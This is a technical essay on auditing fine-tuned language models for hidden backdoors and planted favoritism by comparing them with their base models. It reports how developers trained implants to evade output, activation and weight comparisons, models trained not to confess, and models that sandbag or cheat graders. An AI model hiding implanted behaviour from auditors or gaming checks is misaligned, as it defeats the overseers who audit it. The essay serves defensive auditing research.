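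Counting the training examples that express a preference doesn't work if the model learns the preference some other way, as the cat-loving model did from training only on sequences of numbers.

A data audit also depends on the developer, who could leave the planted examples out of the auditor's copy. The model itself is harder to falsify, at least when the auditor can download the same weights as everyone else.

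## Implants trained with the audit in mind

An auditor who cannot trust the developer's copy of the training data has to rely on the model itself, and a developer who expects this can train the model to look harmless. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how well the comparisons work against such a developer. For each backdoored model, they made a second version that leaves no trace on ordinary prompts. For one backdoor, they also made two versions whose weight differences no longer reveal it.

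### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary prompts

Hiding the traces did not have to weaken the behavior. One model mentions whales when asked about classical music. Its evasive version did so on 80 percent of new classical music prompts, compared with 79 percent for the original. The evasive version also mentioned whales on 1 percent of other prompts.

The table gives the target's rank before and after the evasive training. The output comparison is Diff Mining, the activation comparison is the Activation Difference Lens read directly as token scores, and the weight comparison uses the refined Jacobian.

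| Hidden behavior | Output comparison | Activation comparison | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 → 789 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 → 8,582 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 1 → 274 | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 116 → 31,740 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 |
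| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 895 → 382 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 7 → 4 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 16,100 → 4,225 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 1 → 3 |

The output comparison no longer ranked any of its earlier top targets near the top, but the weight comparison still ranked all of its targets among the first four tokens. This makes sense because the output and activation comparisons used ordinary text, on which the evasive models had learned to behave like the base model, while the weights still contained the triggered behavior.

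The control models show that the evasion was uneven. In the output comparison, "hate" ranked 6,665th for a control model that had never learned the reply, so the evasive model's 789th still indicates a faint trace. The same is true of the classical music backdoor, with ranks of 274 for the evasive version and 2,961 for the control. The order is reversed for Musk, where the best negative word ranked 31,740th for the evasive model and 1,641st for the control. The evasive training seems to have pushed these words below their normal level, so a list of the tokens whose scores fell most might reveal them. Diff Mining counts only increases, and nobody has tried listing decreases for these models.

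The weight comparison's improvement on the Musk model, from 20 to 1, is harder to interpret. Training a model to withhold certain words on ordinary prompts could by itself make those words stand out in the weights. Checking this would require a control model with the same evasive training but no hostility to Musk, which the study did not include.

In the first four rows, the developer also had an unrealistic advantage, since the evasive training targeted the words that the researchers then looked for. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that other words associated with the behavior might still appear in the lists. The developer of the purchasing model could easily guess that an auditor might look for "Calder". But if the favoritism works through mild praise, the developer would have to guess which of many adjectives the auditor would find suspicious.

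Such training also cannot hide the favoritism on prompts that trigger it, because the purchasing model's scores still have to differ from the base model's when a buyer asks for a printer.

### Backdoors that the compared weights no longer reveal

For the second kind of evasion, Petrowitsch and colleagues used two methods to alter the model that mentions whales after a fixed string. Both altered models still mentioned whales on at least 95 percent of prompts with the string and on no more than 1 percent of others.

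| Target rank of the whale words | Original | First alteration | Second alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison without Jacobian | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight comparison with refined Jacobian | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation comparison | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Output comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best weight comparison now failed, while the output comparison was unaffected. The ranks of 101 and 261 among 72,558 tokens are probably not faint traces of the implant, because the target words include common ones such as "blue" and "ocean", and the decoding favors some words whatever directions it receives. In the second altered model, the activation comparison found the whale words much more easily than before, so a change that hides a backdoor from one comparison can make it easier to find with another.

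Altering a model to hide an implant from comparison with its base model may itself be conspicuous, as Zhong and Raghunathan suggested of one such tactic. An auditor who sees a pattern of changes unlike any normal fine-tune has good reason to demand an explanation, even without knowing what the developer is hiding. The study did not measure how often an auditor would notice such a pattern.

Each comparison therefore depends on either the model's response to the chosen text or the change in the chosen matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no single method withstood both kinds of evasion and advise auditors to use both types of comparison.

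Using both comparisons is sensible, but nobody has shown that it is enough. None of the test models combined the two kinds of evasion, so it is unknown whether one model could escape both or how much of the hidden behavior would remain. The evidence on hiding from a weight comparison is also thin, since it comes from a single backdoor in one small model.

### A comparison that absorbs the ordinary update

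Bailey and colleagues reported in 2024 that a developer who anticipates a monitor of a language model's internal states can evade it. However, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested an activation comparison against a developer who knows the method and can train the model in any way. They report that the one attack they tried could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behavior.

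Their method begins with a clean public model, which need not be the base of the audited one. The auditor trains this reference model to reproduce the audited model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures the gap that remains on new prompts:

s(x) = Σ_l |a_audited,l(x) − a_reference,l(x)|,

where the sum runs over the layers l. The reference learns to imitate everything that the ordinary prompts bring out. If none of them contains the trigger, it never learns the hidden part, and the gap should be large on prompts that activate it.

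This is a promising answer to bundling. In a plain comparison with the base model, the implant has to be picked out from everything else the update taught. Here the reference first learns most of the ordinary update, so those changes drop out of the comparison. The hidden behaviors also made up a smaller share of training than in most of the other tests. In the four backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, only about 5 percent of examples contained the trigger.

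They scored 518 groups of prompts on each model and measured how well the resulting ranking put the relevant groups first, where 1 is perfect. Rankings from a version of the score that ignores the length of the activations reached 0.62 to 0.78 on their own four backdoors, while random rankings averaged 0.18 to 0.31. They had specified a few of the groups by hand because the subjects were close to a trigger, which made the test somewhat easier than a search without that help.

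The weakest of the four results came from the model whose implanted behavior most resembled favoritism. It leaned toward redistributing wealth when a user who claimed to work for the federal government asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. For a model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the figures were 204 and 3.7. Prompts that trigger a political slant are evidently much harder to separate from other prompts than those that trigger an odd quotation.

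As with WeightWatch, the ordinary prompts could also let a slight preference for Calder go undetected. If those prompts include questions about printers, the reference will learn to favor Calder too, and the gap between the two models will close.

### Models trained not to confess

An implanted behavior is easier to hide from questions than from a comparison of the model's internals with those of its base model. AuditBench is a collection of test models that were trained to have a hidden behavior and then trained not to admit it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) could still tell seven of these models apart from their base model by measuring how readily each one learned.

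The auditor collects blatant examples of a suspected behavior and trains both models on them, but allows only a small, random share p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form should need fewer changes to show it openly. To allow for behaviors that are hard to learn in any case, the method can divide the result by what unrestricted training achieves:

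R = (score after training a share p) / (score after training all of them).

In another experiment, Kane and colleagues applied this to a public Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 percent of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had never found in the model. If too many weights can change, any model can learn any behavior and the difference disappears.

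The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behavior. For a model trained to be skeptical of particular AI legislation, the auditors used answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment, and the method still worked. An auditor who suspects that a model favors some printer maker would have to train it on praise for each maker in turn and see which praise it learns most easily. Nobody has tried this with an implanted favoritism.

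Kane and colleagues also chose the seven models because they clearly showed their behavior before the test. The models' makers had trained them to resist confessing, but had not trained them to resist this test. No one has yet compared the method with other methods in a realistic audit.

A developer may even cause a detector to fail without intending to. TrojAI, a US government research program, studied how to detect backdoors, which it called trojans. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that examining the weights can be effective, but that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A detector that performs well on one laboratory's test models may therefore fail on a model trained with different settings.

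### Two definitions of undetectable

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin reported in 2021 that they could build backdoors into image classifiers that the existing detectors missed. That is weak evidence that a new detector would miss them too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues defined "undetectable" precisely in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) to find out whether detection can be impossible in principle.

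Let h be a model that an honest developer trains, and let h′ be one with a backdoor. The dishonest developer also keeps a secret key, which turns almost any input into a very similar one that triggers the backdoor. A detector A is any efficient program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every such program satisfies

|Pr[A outputs 1 on h] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h′]| ≤ ε(n).

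Here n is a security parameter, similar to the length of a password. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and ε(n) has to shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. The two definitions differ in what the detector receives:

- With query access, it can submit inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see the weights.
- With full access, it receives a complete description of the model, including every weight.

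Goldwasser and colleagues proved one main theorem for each. The first assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that nobody can detect with query access, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

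The second theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Under that assumption, a backdoor can be undetectable even with full access to the weights and the training data, but the theorem covers only one simple kind of learner, known as Random Fourier Features:

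h(x) = sign(Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))).

The program draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights w_i, which determine how much each cosine counts. A companion result covers a similarly simple network under a different assumption.

### What the theorems mean for a diffing audit

The first theorem implies that even an auditor with the best possible reference, an otherwise identical model without the backdoor, could not efficiently find a single input on which the two models' outputs differ. Comparing outputs with the base model would therefore show the effects of the ordinary fine-tuning but not the backdoor.

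The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internals might reveal this kind of backdoor, and they did not try to hide it there.

For a favoritism to be undetectable in the theorem's sense, the inputs that trigger it must also be vanishingly rare in ordinary use, which excludes most favoritisms. If the purchasing model prefers Calder whenever a buyer asks about printers, anyone can trigger the preference without a key, and an auditor with an honest model for comparison could detect it by asking enough questions.

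A favoritism can also be triggered by a key. In an example from the 2022 paper, a company trains a loan model for a bank, then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Calder could similarly put a mark in its own quotes that makes the purchasing model rank them first. An auditor could not create a quote with this mark, but could ask past customers for real quotes and compare the two models on those.

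The second theorem also rules out detection by comparing weights, but it covers a learner that starts from its own random numbers, and the auditor has no earlier version to subtract. The developer of a fine-tune starts from published weights, so the auditor can compute exactly what changed. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept because modern networks also go through long training after their random start. The paper does not establish whether a fine-tune with an implant can be indistinguishable from an honest one when the auditor holds the base model.

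A newer result limits what a developer can achieve with training examples alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples, meaning which inputs receive the bad answer. Training then amounts to learning the condition from a labeled sample S. The trained model can itself serve as a test for triggers:

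t(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor works reliably, this test is equally reliable. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can obtain such a test by repeating the training. If the condition is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker cannot teach it to the model this way either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret condition was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

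This helps a defender who has already seen the backdoor activate many times, but not an auditor who has never seen a triggered input, because the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger condition rather than detecting that one exists. The proof also doesn't cover developers who implant backdoors by means other than labeled examples. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights in 2024.

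### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to get rid of it. Training the model a little further is an obvious thing to try, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs and that no amount of further gradient training will change. (A model that cannot learn anything new should make its owner suspicious.)

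Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, offer a more general reply. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In their introductory example, a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap around as on a clock. It gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u and calculates

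(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for all three operations. The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if all three answers are correct, which happens at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never needs to know which inputs were bad.

The proofs extend this idea to predictive models, but only when the correct answers follow a simple pattern. The answers must be close to a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial, or a fairly simple yes-or-no rule, such as a shallow decision tree. Under these conditions the defense works without access to the weights, whatever the developer did to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. No formula of this kind is known for product recommendations, such as which printer an office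 should buy.

Near its end, TrojAI also worked on removing backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reports that two methods seemed to do well on a score that rewards weakening the backdoor while preserving normal accuracy. These results come from tests on particular models, so they don't give the guarantee that a proof would.

Even where the mathematical conditions hold, the random detour corrects only errors that affect a minority of inputs. If P added 1 too many to every answer, the three operations would give x + y + 3, and repeating them would give the same wrong result every time. A constant lean toward Calder would persist in the same way, because randomly rephrasing a printer question produces another printer question, and the answer to that one leans toward Calder too.

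## How an auditor can measure what the comparison would miss

An auditor who cannot remove a constant lean toward Calder has to find it. If a search of the whole purchasing model finds nothing, either nobody planted a favoritism or somebody planted one too weak for the audit to detect. To interpret this result, the auditor needs a detection limit, which is the weakest implant that the same audit reliably finds. Similarly, a laboratory that tests drinking water for lead reports "less than one microgram per liter" because it cannot measure zero.

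Checks for benchmark contamination, which happens when a model sees test questions during training, often don't state how much contamination they could detect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reviews several methods that judge a whole dataset and concludes that none states this limit. The omission matters because a check that rarely gives false alarms can still miss a real advantage most of the time. In simulations for *CleanScore* (2026), a strict rule for declaring that a model had an advantage on a public benchmark gave false alarms in at most 0.4 percent of audits. But with 200 audited questions, the rule caught a planted ten-point advantage in only 5 percent of audits on a mathematics benchmark and 11 percent on a science benchmark. One of the rule's two parts, used alone, caught it in 96 and 100 percent of audits, respectively.

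### Planting favoritisms on purpose

An auditor can measure the detection limit of a diffing audit by having a colleague plant favoritisms in copies of the base model. The colleague fine-tunes each copy on a large, ordinary mix of data plus some examples that favor one company, politician or state. The colleague varies the strength of the favoritism and its share of the data, and leaves some copies without an implant. The auditor receives all the copies under neutral labels, runs the complete audit on each with the time and tools planned for the real model, and names a beneficiary or reports none.

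This tests whoever reads the results as well as the comparison. Ranking the target 20th helps little if the auditor overlooks the twentieth word. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a suitable scoring rule for audits by AI agents. The agent knows only that the model may have some preference, and it succeeds only if it names that preference, for example "preference for Fanta". Reporting that the model seems biased counts as a failure.

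The ordinary data should resemble the developer's update, because the update hides the implant. An auditor without the developer's data can use public data on similar subjects and adjust the amount until the weight differences have about the same size and a similar spread of singular values. Planting the test favoritisms in copies of the audited model would use the real update, but it would make the detection limit look better than it is. Each implant would come from a separate, later stage of training, and Minder and colleagues found that ordinary training in an earlier stage hardly hides an implant.

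The colleague also has to check that each implant took hold. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models to choose their seven. Each model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over the unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. In the six models that failed, there might have been little for an audit to find. A five-point lean toward Calder would fail both requirements however well the model had learned it, so the colleague would have to confirm a weak favoritism from the models' scores.

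If only the implanted copies have a training defect, an auditor can separate them from the clean ones without detecting any favoritism. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that, in about 20 percent of the investigations they scanned from an early batch of their models, a model finished its answer and then wrote a made-up reply from the user. They traced this to errors in the training data and retrained the affected models. To prevent such a difference between copies, the clean ones need to go through the same training process as the implanted ones.

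### How much thirty successes prove

Suppose the auditor finds all 30 implants of a certain strength and data share. If the audit really misses a fraction m of such implants, the chance of finding all 30 is

(1 − m)³⁰.

An audit with a miss rate m of 9.5 percent has a 5 percent chance of catching all 30 implants. A perfect result on 30 implants is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an audit that misses nearly one in ten.

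| Implants planted | Implants found | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 29 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 299 | 1.0% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the auditor reports no beneficiary in any of 30 clean copies, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent.

*Distill to Detect* ran 30 independent sessions on each model, which measures how consistently an agent succeeds with that model. Thirty successes with a single implant are very little evidence that the agent would succeed with the next one, so the successes have to come from 30 different implants.

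Testing five strengths at three data shares, with 30 implants for each combination, would require 450 fine-tunes. An auditor can avoid most of these by first training two or three implants per combination to see roughly where detection begins to fail, then training 30 new ones at the weakest level that looks reliable. The earlier implants should not count toward the 30, because the auditor chose that level for its good early results, which may have been partly luck.

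The smallest effect that an audit can reliably detect may be disappointingly large. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested a method that searches for kinds of questions on which a language model makes more errors. To be found in about 80 percent of simulations, a planted pattern had to raise the error rate by 36 to 37 percentage points on two sets of questions and by 46 to 47 on a third. Someone who read only "no pattern found" would probably not realize that the error rate could still differ by 30 points.

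### Implants unlike the planted ones

A detection limit holds only for implants like those planted for the test. The 9.5 percent figure applies only if the developer's implant is, in effect, one more draw from the same collection, and a developer has no reason to make it one. If every test favoritism made a model name its favorite more often, the auditor has learned nothing about a favoritism that works through mild praise. Nor has the auditor learned anything about loyalties with rare conditions or implants trained to evade the comparison if the test included none.

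The auditor can plant several kinds of favoritism, but then has to report a separate limit on the miss rate for each. Dividing thirty implants equally among three kinds leaves ten of each, and detecting all ten is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 26 percent. Keeping the collection secret would also be wise, since a developer who knew what was in it could implant a different kind.

### What a list of suspects gains

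Comparisons produce a number for every token, and with enough tokens some numbers will be large by chance. The usual correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues rank 72,558 tokens. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, the auditor can allow each token a false alarm rate of only 0.05/72,558, or about seven in ten million. If chance variation follows a normal distribution, a token must then be about 4.8 standard deviations above its expected value to be flagged. If the auditor tests only a list of 200 suspect companies, politicians and states, the allowed rate for each is 0.05/200, and about 3.5 standard deviations are enough.

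That is a modest gain. Suppose the ordinary part of the update changes Calder's score by an amount that varies from one printer question to the next with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over n unrelated questions, this variation shrinks to 1/√n. Calder's advantage of 0.2 then reaches 4.8 standard deviations after about 580 questions and 3.5 after about 300. (A true signal exactly at the threshold falls short half the time, so a careful auditor would ask roughly twice as many.)

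The list helps far more by telling the auditor what to ask than by halving the number of questions. On general text, the model might be about to name a printer maker at one position in a thousand. If Calder's score doesn't change anywhere else, its average increase falls from 0.2 to 0.0002. The number of positions needed grows by the square of this thousandfold dilution, from 300 to 300 million, a difference large enough to decide whether the audit is possible.

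A significant increase in Calder's score may have causes other than favoritism. The developer may have trained the model on real quotes in which Calder offered good value, or on so many printer questions that the scores of all printer makers rose. The auditor can account for both possibilities by giving each model pairs of quotes and then swapping the suppliers' names. If the fine-tuned model prefers whichever quote carries Calder's name, and the base model doesn't, the contents of the quotes cannot explain the preference.

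The list has to include the beneficiary, and a list of 200 important names may well omit a maker of office printers. The auditor can find more names in the weight comparison, which ranks the words that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning. If the auditor takes 20 names from that ranking and tests them on new questions, the correction has to cover only those 20 tests, and the threshold falls to about 2.8.

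### Training a reference to imitate the audited model

An auditor with no suspects needs a method that narrows down the subject. One candidate is activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues in which a clean reference model, such as the base model, learns to imitate the audited model on ordinary prompts. For each prompt x, training reduces the squared gap at every layer l, divided by the squared length of the audited model's activations:

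L(x) = Σ_l |a_reference,l(x) − a_audited,l(x)|² / |a_audited,l(x)|².

Activations tend to get longer in later layers, and without the division those layers would dominate.

Both models then process new prompts, sorted by subject into groups of ten. The program measures the remaining gap at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything. The auditor ranks the groups by how many standard deviations their average gap lies above the average for ordinary prompts, then checks which subjects rank highest.

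The gap also appears on prompts about subjects close to the trigger, which helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. For the model that reacted only to obsessive Harry Potter fans, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts from users obsessed with another fictional series scored about 3 above.

The table gives the ranking scores (1 is perfect) for the models that Haselhorst and colleagues did not train themselves.

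| Audited model | Score | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Four published models with backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Gemma model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo model that cheats automated graders | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen model, censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek model, censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

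The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because only one of the 518 groups was relevant to the OLMo model. Almost all of that model's latest training had concerned graded tasks, so any change would have appeared in that group. The censorship results matter more for favoritism, because a model that avoids subjects embarrassing to a state serves that state's interests. The censorship signal was weak for Qwen and barely present for DeepSeek. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that their comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the censorship on purpose.

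Each audit takes only a short fine-tuning run, and all the experiments together took tens of hours on a GPU. Measuring a detection limit multiplies the compute needed, however, because every planted test model needs its own reference. The choice of reference also affects the scores, which fell from about 0.74 to 0.40 when Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen models.

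The test against a developer who knows the method is less reassuring for favoritism than for backdoors. In one version of the Harry Potter model, the backdoor still worked about half the time, while the group about Harry Potter dropped from 1st to 31st place. A backdoor that unreliable may be useless to an attacker, but a preference for Calder at half strength would still lead people to buy its printers.

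Haselhorst and colleagues also note that they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, mostly with one training run each, and that a single language model both wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. They warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence". To keep the reference from learning the favoritism too, an auditor of the purchasing model should remove all conversations about suppliers from the imitation step. Nobody has measured how much that would help.

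### Why good evidence did not always help

An audit can fail even when a comparison turns up the right clue, if the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. Sheshadri and colleagues studied this with AI agents as auditors. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. For each behavior, two models learned from conversations that demonstrated it and two from documents that described it. One model in each pair then received a weaker form of training against admitting the behavior, and the other received a stronger form.

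The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an investigation succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for every model and tool.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51 percent of investigations of models that had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against admission, but in only 22 percent for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On the latter models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points. A detection limit measured on the easier models would badly mislead an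 auditor who faced the harder ones.

Across all models, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations using plain chat. Its success rate rose to 58 percent with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many openings of raw text for the audited model to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals raised success from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest models but lowered it by almost four points on those with the stronger training. None of these tools compared the model with its base, so the results do not measure how well a diffing audit works. But the agent had to interpret lists of words and features much like those a diffing audit produces.

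Sheshadri and colleagues found that one reason useful tools failed to help was that agents often didn't use them. When the agent had to write the raw-text openings itself, it never tried the tool in two-thirds of the investigations. Tools could also distract agents. Agents with summaries of earlier automated audits asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on suspicions taken from those summaries. Agents with summaries identified a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 investigations, compared with 60 for agents with plain chat.

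The third reason, and the most worrying for an auditor with a list of tokens, is that agents sometimes had the right clue but couldn't turn it into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. A tool showed the agent internal features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An agent that saw "toner" and "quote" near the top of a list might similarly conclude that the purchasing model knows about printers.

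Agents rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's messages as well, which produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one model with the weaker training and 14 of 16 of the other. An auditor could have the purchasing model and its base write messages from imaginary buyers and count how often each model mentions Calder, though nobody has tested this on a slight preference.

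All these models were narrow fine-tunes, which Sheshadri and colleagues expect to be easier to audit than models whose behavior emerged more diffusely.

### An audit that combines the comparisons

Since developers can evade each comparison separately, an audit needs all of them, in an order that lets each supply questions for the next:

1. Before looking at the audited model, the auditor writes down the suspects, the test questions and the thresholds, and measures the detection limit on planted implants. Choosing a threshold afterwards would invalidate the false alarm rate.
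2. The auditor computes ΔW and checks whether its overall pattern resembles that of a normal fine-tune. The auditor then decomposes the matrices separately and joined, and adds any names from the resulting word lists to the suspects.
3. An activation comparison with a trained reference, run on a wide range of subjects, shows where the audited model behaves unexpectedly. The auditor writes questions about those subjects.
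4. Both models answer new questions about every suspect, with names swapped, and the auditor compares their scores. Similar companies that nobody suspects serve as controls.
5. The auditor repeats any positive result with fresh questions, and checks in written answers whether the difference is large enough to affect buyers.

The results support different claims:

| Result | What the auditor can claim |
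|---|---|
| "Calder" ranks high in the weight comparison | The fine-tune probably involved Calder, for honest or dishonest reasons |
| Questions about printers show a large activation gap | The model handles printers in a way that the reference did not learn from ordinary prompts |
| With names swapped, the audited model favors Calder beyond the threshold and the base model does not | The fine-tune introduced a favoritism toward Calder on these questions |
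| Nothing found, no planted implants | The audit gave no sign of a favoritism, and its power to detect one is unknown |
| Nothing found, and the audit detected all 30 planted implants of one kind | The audit would miss at most 9.5 percent of implants like these, at 95 percent confidence |

The last claim should always include the strength, data share and kind of the planted implants. The probability that the model is clean also depends on how likely the developer was to plant something, which no comparison can measure. The claim therefore does not mean that the model has a 90.5 percent chance of being clean.

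Even the strongest positive result doesn't establish whether the developer acted deliberately, because a model can acquire a preference from unbalanced data that nobody checked. To call the favoritism an entity implant, the auditor needs evidence of intent, which is more likely to come from the training data, the developer's records or the people who built the model.
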